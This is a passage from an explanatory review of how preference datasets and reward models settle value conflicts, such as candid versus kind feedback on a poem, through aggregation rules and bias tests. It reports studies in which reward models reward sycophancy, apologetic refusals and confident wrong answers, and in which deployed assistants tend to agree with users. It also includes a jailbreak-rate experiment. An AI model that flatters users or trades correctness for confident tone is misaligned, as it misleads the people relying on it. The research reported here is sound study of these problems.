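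*UltraFeedback* (2023) aimed more broadly to improve models with AI feedback at a large scale. GPT-4 rates four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on separate criteria, such as how well each answer follows the instruction. The models that write the answers have separate instructions. Under the one on helpfulness, a model should give accurate and relevant information, but its content should also be "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". If a user wants feedback on a weak poem, accuracy and positivity conflict, and a model with this instruction may settle the conflict in its answer before GPT-4 rates anything.

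Because GPT-4 rates each criterion separately, some conflicts are visible in the data. If one answer scores 5 for truthfulness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 3 and 5, the two criteria clearly conflict. But a developer who averages the ratings to choose a winner gets a tie. Averaging counts a point of truthfulness the same as a point of helpfulness, although no annotator judged that weighting to be right.

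### Quality checks that could remove conflicts

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public DPO datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*: UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, ORPO, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used one language model to label each prompt's task and quality, and a separate reward model to score both answers. Requests for information made up 49 percent of UltraFeedback and 51 percent of HelpSteer. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2 to 6 percent of the general datasets. Feedback on a user's own writing, where candour and kindness often conflict, is therefore probably rare in them.

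In every dataset except the one for code, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat the rest as potentially mislabelled. For their new mixture, they kept only pairs where the reward model's scores matched the label and filtered for prompt quality. The mixture was 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and raised one Llama model's average benchmark score from 53.96 to 56.04.

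That result is good for general ability, but the filter could also shift a value tradeoff. Suppose annotators preferred a candid review and the reward model scores a kind one higher. The filter would delete the pair as an error, so the remaining data would reflect the reward model's ranking instead of the annotators'. The study measured tasks and quality but did not label values, so it cannot show how often this happened.

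### Differences between the paired answers

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways its paired answers differ, from its *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which answer wins.

The researchers first converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds its input from a small number of features, on these differences. It learned 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and the researchers kept descriptions that a smaller model could apply successfully to new pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length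 constant. Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

The developers of PRISM and Community Alignment determined which value conflicts annotators could judge by choosing where the answers came from. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with subjects such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, so they differ more in substance.

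Some of the features resemble the conflict over the poem. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism had a win rate 12 percentage points higher. Reddit users instead favoured answers that took a critical stance. Neither result shows whether the criticism was deserved, so both are only indirect evidence about candour.

The contrast over refusals is sharper. On LMArena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers to their own prompts, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. The difference may come from the instructions rather than from how the two groups weigh harm, because HH-RLHF's red-teamers had to mark the more harmful answer, whereas LMArena's voters could choose the one they liked.

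Movva and colleagues also showed that such pairs affect training. They trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, and it chose the safe answer in only 8.9 percent of the safety items on a standard test, where guessing would give 25 percent. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, this rose to 46.2 percent, with no significant change in the other scores. A fairly small set of conflict items can therefore have a large effect on a reward model if their labels all favor the same value.

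### When values come with a style

The same study found a misleading correlation in Community Alignment. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject, even on questions where it is relevant.

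Holding length constant does not remove other differences in style. Headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate on LMArena by 19 points, and 45 percent of pairs differed in their use of such formatting. If candid reviews tend to list a poem's faults as bullet points, the formatting accounts for some of their apparent advantage.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared how well style and stated principles predict the scores people give to answers. It used PRISM, where 1,396 people first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety, and then scored 29,347 answers. The researchers built a simple text-based measure for each of seven such qualities. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, predicted the scores at least as well as these measures.

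One explanation is that the text measures were poor. People who prioritised a quality did favour answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on it, so their principles had some bearing on their scores. But a reward model takes only text as input. When a principle is hard to detect in the wording, the model is likely to rely too much on length, which is easy to detect.

### How the conditions of labelling tilt choices

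Instructions can change which model crowdworkers rate higher, even if the models' answers stay the same. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones. The researchers suspect that this instruction lowered the ratings of their earlier helpful-and-harmless model and raised those of a model trained only for helpfulness. They did not run the same comparison under both instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

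An instruction also works only as far as annotators can apply it. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. In such pairs, annotators can choose an answer that looks helpful over one that is honest, even though they meant to reward both helpfulness and honesty.

The person who writes the prompt decides which conflicts come up. HH-RLHF's red-teamers had no definition of harm, so some asked about violent crimes and one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. These comparisons all count equally in training. The workers also continued each conversation from the answer they had picked, so red-teaming conversations tended to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless,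 and advised others to let conversations move in the better direction. In both parts of the dataset, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers, and someone who has just shared their own poem may value kindness more than a stranger would.

The annotator's state of mind could matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately. Suppose a fraction $f$ of judgements come from annotators in such a state, which raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ. The overall probability is then

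$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f$ = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the validating answer, and a reward model that fits this split perfectly scores that answer 0.12 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because it always favors the validating answer.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, those judgements are about as informative as those of 48 independent people. The correlation does not change the size of the average shift.

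All of this follows from the model's assumptions, and the values of $f$, δ and the correlation are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured a shift in any annotator, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, which is a different job. They plan a pilot to test whether they can reliably measure validating language in three checkpoints of the Tulu 3 model, but even a positive result would not show that annotators' strain had caused that language.

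The little evidence from red-teaming points the other way. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that participants enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions, although they could choose topics they were comfortable with. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would need to track individual annotators' judgements over time and know what each person had been exposed to, but companies that collect preference data rarely release such records.

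## How disagreeing annotators are combined into one ranking

Careful annotators with the same instructions can still disagree about the poem because they weigh candour and kindness differently. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training has to combine their judgements into one ranking. Developers usually pool the comparisons and fit the Bradley-Terry model without deliberately choosing a rule for combining them. This is in effect an election in which the annotators are voters and the answers are candidates.

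### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. When two people disagree about the same reviews, the model receives the same text with opposite labels, and nothing in its input shows that the labels came from different people.

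They proved that under hidden context the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average win rate against the others. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and there are $m$ answers, then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The theorem assumes that all pairs of answers come up equally often, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the model can give each answer any score. The proof looks at the point where the loss is lowest. There, every answer satisfies

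$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins predicted from the scores if $a$ is compared with each rival once, and the right side is its actual number of wins. An answer with a higher score is more likely to beat each rival, so it has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

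Developers often add a small penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that the actual average win rate then equals the predicted rate plus a small multiple of the score, which leaves the order unchanged. With or without the penalty, only the totals have to match, so the model can be wrong about individual pairs.

### How a third review changes the winner

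Suppose annotators compare three reviews of the weak poem. The candid one names both faults, the tactful one praises an image before mentioning the last stanza, and the flattering one contains only praise. Sixty percent rank them candid, tactful, flattering, and the other 40 percent rank them tactful, flattering, candid.

| Win rate | Against candid | Against tactful | Against flattering | Average |
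|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tactful | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The tactful review ranks first, although a majority of annotators prefer the candid one to it. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for tactful, 1.24 for candid and 0 for flattering. The reward model therefore predicts that annotators prefer tactful to candid 58 percent of the time, but they do so 40 percent of the time.

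If the developer removes the flattering review, the candid review beats the tactful one 60 to 40 and scores 0.41 higher, even though no annotator has changed their preference between the two. The flattering review had raised the tactful review's score relative to the candid one, because all annotators rank the flattering review below the tactful one but 40 percent rank it above the candid one. So the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers the developer offers.

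The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears. In this example, the tactful review leads only if the flattering review is compared with each of the others more than half as often as they are compared with each other. Adding three lightly reworded copies of the candid review also changes the ranking, giving each candid version an average win rate of 0.54 and lowering the tactful review's to 0.52. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates using answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. The near-duplicates changed the standard reward model much more than a version that gave similar answers less weight.

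Most prompts in preference datasets have only two answers, and a model that could score each answer separately would follow the majority on each pair. But real reward models tend to give similar scores to similar texts. If candid, tactful and flattering reviews recur across thousands of poems, a reward model may learn roughly one score per style, and the styles are then ranked against each other much as the three reviews were. The theorem applies less closely when the model can adjust those scores to each poem.

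### Majority labels, pooled labels and average utility

A developer with several judgements of each pair can keep only the majority's choice. In the example, that puts the candid review first, but the data then look as if everyone had preferred it, including the 40 percent who ranked it last.

Majorities can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a third of annotators rank the reviews candid, tactful, flattering, another third tactful, flattering, candid, and the rest flattering, candid, tactful. Two-thirds then prefer candid to tactful, two-thirds prefer tactful to flattering, and two-thirds prefer flattering to candid, so no set of scores can match all three majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if preferences are independent random draws. Real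 annotators share many opinions, so cycles are probably rarer in practice.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes *soft labels* as an alternative to majority voting. A soft label records how annotators split, such as 0.6 when 60% of them prefer the candid response. This preserves the disagreement in the data, but in the Bradley-Terry loss a soft label of 0.6 has the same effect as pooling 60 votes against 40. The fitted scores therefore still follow the Borda count.

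Neither method records how strongly people prefer one review to another. Suppose the larger group rates the candid, tactful and flattering reviews 10, 3 and 0 out of 10, and the smaller group rates them 4, 6 and 5. The candid review has the highest average, at 7.6 against 4.2 for the tactful one. If the larger group's ratings are instead 8, 7 and 2 and the smaller group's are 1, 8 and 6, the tactful review has the highest average, at 7.4 against 5.2 for the candid one. Annotators who always choose the review they rate higher would make the same choices in both cases.

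Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. With the first set of ratings, pooling contradicts both the majority and the average. They also showed that pooling gives the right order when annotators' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness might meet that condition, but a conflict over values often won't, because the candid review divides people much more than the tactful one does.

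Their hypothetical example of the harm is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but could leave the others without the money they need for college.

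Comparisons contain some information about the strength of preferences if people with weak preferences choose less consistently. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how pooling annotators' comparisons loses much of this information. Suppose 70 percent of annotators value the candid review 1 unit more than the tactful one, and 30 percent value it 3 units less. Average utility favours the tactful review by 0.2, but if each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, the candid review wins 53 percent of comparisons. Even if the minority's dislike grew without limit, the candid review would still win 51 percent. More generally, when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted model is a weighted average of the annotators' preferences that gives the least weight to the people whose choices are most predictable.

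### When the hidden context is the instruction

In HH-RLHF, the hidden context is whether a crowdworker was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Because reward models could often predict this from the prompt, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. They then trained reward models from the pretrained-only Llama 2 7B and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick an assistant into a harmful answer.

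They also introduced *distributional preference learning* (DPL), in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives probabilities for ten fixed scores. Conflicting labels on an answer should lead to a wide spread of scores. In the table, the jailbreak rate is the share of jailbreak prompts for which the reward model prefers the harmful answer to a safe one. "Cautious" means that the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the range, at the lowest 1 percent.

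| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL detected the mixture without labels showing which instruction applied. In the version with a mean and spread, the text of an answer explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpful data and 77 percent for the harmless data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. In both versions, DPL by itself had a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model, and the improvement came from the cautious ranking.

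That ranking settles conflicts by a new rule, which penalizes any answer that one of the standards rates very badly. In the poem example, it would penalize the candid review, which divides annotators, even if the criticism were correct. The relabelling also made the conflict sharper than in the original data, so the experiment is better evidence of what hidden context can do than of how much it normally affects HH-RLHF.

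### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied the worst case. They define *distortion* as the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what was possible. In their model, each annotator gives each answer a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability

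$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(a)-u(b)]\big)$$

where κ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with optimization pressure.)

If each annotator provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.5 for κ = 5. To prove this, they constructed a population where a small minority values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority slightly prefers any of the other answers. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50, so the data give no clue as to which answer the minority needs.

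*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that would win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy, rather than one that maximizes a single score. In the poem example, if nothing restricted how far the policy could move, it would choose the candid review whether or not the flattering one was available.

Standard reward-model training has a weaker guarantee. If the policy can move freely, the distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 for κ = 5. If the policy must stay close to the reference policy, the worst case grows exponentially with κ. DPO has the same distortion as standard training in this analysis.

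The exponential case arises when the answers in the preference data differ from those the reference policy produces. Suppose annotators mostly compare answers A and B with a popular answer C. The reward model then ranks A and B by how well they do against C, so a tiny minority that loves B can put it ahead even though nearly everyone else prefers A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the remaining options are A and B, and optimization favors B.

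Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured smaller losses in data from real people. They used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person for training, and calculated distortion from the ratings of held-out people. For the worst-off of six overlapping groups, distortion averaged 1.28 under NLHF. Their own method, which can serve different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08. Choosing a coffee at random also did better than NLHF, at 1.12, because NLHF raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups.

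The study assumed that people always choose the coffee they rate higher. This makes κ infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee, but the losses were still moderate. The study did not test standard reward-model training, however, and people may disagree less strongly about coffee than about values.

### How often the rule changes the outcome

Aouad and colleagues provide the closest estimate for assistant data. They took 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4o-mini estimate the preferences of 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A standard reward model ranked roughly 13 percent of pairs differently from the simulated people's average utility. An alternative loss, which depends only on whether the model predicts the winner and not on the size of the score difference, reduced this to less than 8 percent.

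The remaining 5 points or so are a reasonable first guess at how often the choice of loss matters on ordinary requests. But the people were simulated, and some of the 13 percent may be estimation error that would occur even if everyone agreed. The figure also doesn't show whether the changes systematically favoured one principle.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained models on ratings combined in different ways. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, with about three people per answer. Raters disagreed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers built five training sets by combining the same toxicity ratings in five ways, used each set to train seven models with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers.

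| Rule | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Some of this difference comes from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many labels as there are answers, while requiring unanimity discards most of them. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both produce at most one label per answer. This comparison suggests that the combining rule itself matters, although majority voting may still have left fewer usable labels if three people often gave three different ratings. A drop in toxicity also doesn't show a change in how a model ranks two legitimate principles.

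Studies of content classifiers point to a similar effect, but they do not involve reward models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found signs that a classifier trained on majority labels was overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, where annotators disagreed. The study proposes that reward models have the same problem but does not test this. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels affected which comments the predictions matched annotators on more than how closely they matched overall. Predictions moved towards the middle of the scale, which helps on contested comments and hurts on clear ones.

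None of these experiments counted how many conflict items get a different winner when only the aggregation rule changes. To count them, researchers would need several answers to each prompt and the same people to judge every pair of answers.

### Whether one ranking can be a fair compromise

Developers can defend the pooled ranking as a compromise. In the example, everyone ranks the tactful review first or second, while 40 percent rank the candid one last. An assistant that gives everybody the same review has to disappoint someone, so it is reasonable to avoid the answer that many people like least. Ignoring how strongly people feel also has advantages, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

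The defence is weaker if nobody deliberately chose the compromise. The tactful review won because the flattering one was in the set. If the developer had collected answers from a different model, the candid review might have won. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent who favour candour ranked the tactful review last, its average win rate would fall to 0.4 and the candid review would win with 0.6.

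Developers could also give different groups different answers, as Brodkey and colleagues propose. For the poem, this could mean flattering people who like flattery, which may not help them get published.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that combining preferences is not enough and that an assistant should make disagreement visible. For example, a review could explain that some editors would welcome the repeated stanza and others would cut it. In the paper's small test on questions where values conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to go along with the user and were poor at revising their positions for principled reasons. Training an assistant to describe disagreement would not avoid the problem of aggregation, because annotators would still have to compare a review that does so with the candid and tactful ones.

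## Testing which values a reward model scores higher

A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen. If it scores flattering reviews of poems above candid ones, the tradeoff may be *inherited*, meaning that the annotators preferred flattering reviews and the model learned this correctly. Or it may be an error of *generalization*. For example, the annotators may have preferred candid reviews of poems, but the model learned from thousands of comparisons about recipes and travel plans that they preferred warm wording, and it scores poem reviews the same way. The comparisons need relabelling only if the tradeoff is inherited.

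### What accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons from the preference dataset that were held out of training. Suppose there are 1,000 of these pairs, including 20 conflicts in which the annotators chose the candid review over the kind one. Two reward models each get 75 percent of the other 980 pairs right, but one gets 15 of the 20 conflicts right and the other gets 5. In the conflicts, then, the first model usually scores the candid review higher and the second usually scores the kind one higher. Yet their overall accuracies are 75 and 74 percent, a gap smaller than the sampling error of about 1.4 points.

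Held-out pairs also resemble the training pairs in their topics, annotators and answer styles, so a shortcut that works in training usually works on them too. Separate benchmarks avoid some of this overlap but can have their own shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. In the part on safety, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared, so a reward model could do well there by rewarding apologies, without weighing harm against help. In another part, nine of the ten strongest predictors had to do with length and formatting rather than particular words. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

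### Labels with a known bias

Researchers can study inheritance directly by biasing the labels. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with job recommendations in *From Constitutions to Control*. Each prompt described a person and offered two jobs, one in an occupation where at least 90 percent of workers are women and one where at most 10 percent are. They varied the person's name and pronouns, then flipped a growing share of the preferences that went against the gender stereotype. They trained standard reward models on these labels, used each reward model to select answers, and fine-tuned language models on the selected answers.

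As the bias in the labels grew, the fine-tuned models recommended the stereotyped job more often. They also recommended more films that matched the person's gender, although the biased labels concerned only jobs, so the bias from the labels generalized to films. These results come from the fine-tuned models, so the fine-tuning may have contributed to the spread.

They also tested a simpler reward, a weighted sum of scores on written criteria. It transmitted much less of the bias. One criterion recorded whether the model treated men and women differently, but none recorded who benefited, so there was little way for the weighted sum to be higher for stereotyped responses.

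Annotators' preference for agreement can bias a reward model in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives how this preference leads the model to give a higher reward for endorsing a user's false claim.

### SEAL and the feature imprint

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model on the comparisons it learned from. The study used two models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, both built on DeBERTa, a small language model. OpenAssistant trained one on three datasets of summaries, web answers and instructions, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

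GPT-4 Turbo first labelled 19 features of the answers in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence, refusal and positive tone. Both reward models then scored every answer, and the researchers regressed the scores on the features:

$$r(x,y) = a_x + \sum_k b_k\, f_k(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_k$ is 1 if the answer has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $a_x$ is a separate constant for each pair. The constant accounts for whatever the two answers share, including the prompt, so only differences within a pair affect the estimates. Revel and colleagues call the coefficient $b_k$ the *feature imprint*.

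The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model trained with it. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means that a harmless answer beats an otherwise similar harmful one 30 percent of the time in the first model and 89 percent of the time in the second. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Since HH-RLHF is the main difference between the two models, the increase for harmlessness is good evidence that training on the dataset led the second model to reward it.

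Finally, the researchers counted the pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected. Training on HH-RLHF reduced this share from 43 to 26 percent. However, in 8 percent of all pairs, the model's ranking matched the annotator's before this training but not after.

The reward model's 26 percent disagreement with its own training labels may be mostly noise in those labels. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another about as often, and a reward model that matched every label would have memorized the annotators' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's labels also suggest that many of the disagreements come from noise. Where they favoured one answer, they matched the annotator's choice in 86 percent of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the annotator, but in only 34 percent of those where both disagreed. However, this check favours helpfulness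 over harmlessness, because when one answer was more helpful and the other more harmless, the researchers counted the helpful one as GPT-4 Turbo's choice.

The regression has a similar limitation. Because it adds the features up, it predicts that a harmless but unhelpful answer scores $b_{\text{harmless}} - b_{\text{helpful}}$ higher than a helpful but harmful one on every request. The actual scores on conflict items could follow a different rule. In 73 percent of pairs, both answers had the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the two imprints depend on the remaining 27 percent, and only some of those pairs are conflicts.

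The regression also depends on GPT-4 Turbo to distinguish features that tend to occur together, such as harmlessness and refusal. When two smaller models relabelled 1 percent of the data, their harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of their labels for tone and eloquence were uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's.

An imprint of 2.09 is not enough to tell whether the reward model gives harmlessness more weight than its annotators did, because that comparison also requires the weight implied by the annotators' own choices.

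In one small test of generalization, another language model reworded 1 percent of the pairs while trying to keep their meaning, so the original labels should still have applied. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74 to 71 percent. The odds of a new error rose by 12 or 13 percent when the rewording made the preferred answer less positive or the rejected one more positive. The effect is modest, but errors of this kind could turn a preference for good reviews into a preference for warm ones.

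### Whose opinions the scores match

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with survey respondents instead of annotators. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from US opinion polls, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Yang had seven open reward models score each possible answer, then turned the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

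The alignment measure is 1 minus the distance between these shares and the respondents' shares, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model built on Pythia. The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of demographic group. On OpinionQA, the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

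The absolute figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. Suppose 60 percent of respondents choose the first of two options. A reward model that scores that option 0.4 higher gives it a share of 60 percent, for a perfect alignment of 1. If another model's scores are five times as far apart, the share becomes 88 percent and alignment falls to 0.72, although both models score the same option higher. A model that scores the options equally gets 0.90. Part of the range on PRISM may therefore reflect the scale of the scores. Comparisons between groups within one model are less affected.

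Describing a demographic group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, but newer tests also show limits to this kind of prompting. According to *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models became more accurate when the prompt described a user's values or preferred style, but even the best setting remained more than 25 percent below the ideal.

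Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested whether reward models treat groups equally when the groups ask different questions. They used occupations as the groups and collected 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper's title, and the response was the abstract that experts had written for that paper. They assumed that abstracts are equally good across fields, so a fair model should give each field the same average score. All eight reward models showed statistically significant differences between fields, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs differed.

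These score gaps between prompts are weak evidence about value tradeoffs. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so training does not determine how an answer about physics should score relative to one about economics. Adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt also does not affect policy optimization. The gaps would matter if a developer used the scores to compare answers across prompts, for example to filter a dataset.

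Song and colleagues also report that the two top-ranked models were the fairest, with maximum gaps of 12 and 10 percent of their average scores. Two other models had figures of 263 and −112 percent. But adding a constant to every score would change these percentages without changing any ranking.

### Editing one attribute at a time

In ordinary pairs, a kinder review may also be longer or better written, so a higher score may not be due to its kindness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by changing one attribute of an answer while trying to keep the rest the same. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the attribute, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any general effect of rewriting would appear in both.

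Researchers made 100 pairs of responses for each of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The reward models scored the longer response higher in 60.1 percent of the length pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 percent. In the jargon pairs, the reward models scored the response with more jargon higher 47.5 percent of the time, while people preferred it 20.9 percent of the time.

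The pattern was different for sycophancy, where the reward models favoured the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, and people chose it about half the time. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs. If developers use such judges to label preference data, a reward model could learn the judges' bias. Although the reward models and people had similar averages, the reward models differed from the human majority on 40.6 percent of the individual pairs.

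Some of the differences could arise because a reward model that has learned even a slight preference scores the same version higher every time, while people's votes vary. This cannot explain the result for jargon. People mostly rejected jargon, so a reward model that had learned their preferences perfectly should have favoured it even less often than they did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' own training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models' tolerance for jargon may therefore come from the training data, perhaps because technical terms often came with better content. The models' preferences for length and vagueness are better candidates for errors of generalization. Both attributes had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new judgements,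 yet the reward models favoured them more than people did. However, the training pairs differed in many ways, so these correlations are not a clean estimate of what annotators thought of any single attribute.

The researchers also retrained the models with extra pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted attribute. This lowered the share of pairs in which the models favoured jargon by 26 points and vagueness by 30, while average scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the standard test, hardly changed. A general accuracy score can therefore fail to show a large change in preferences. The models had already favoured sycophancy less often than people did, and retraining lowered their rate further. Their disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, although a change of that size could be chance.

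In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to answers whose correctness they could check, such as adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start. An assistant that is honest about doubt should hedge when it is wrong, but all five reward models tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. This drop is close to a direct measure of how much correctness the models trade for a confident tone.

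An older DeBERTa reward model favoured verbose answers, while several recent reward models penalized them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the recent models had curated their data to remove the preference for length, so they may have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the models' activations, but this did not fix sycophancy.

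All of these tests require someone to choose which attributes to edit. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided that choice in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by scoring every possible one-token answer.

### Early evidence on political bias

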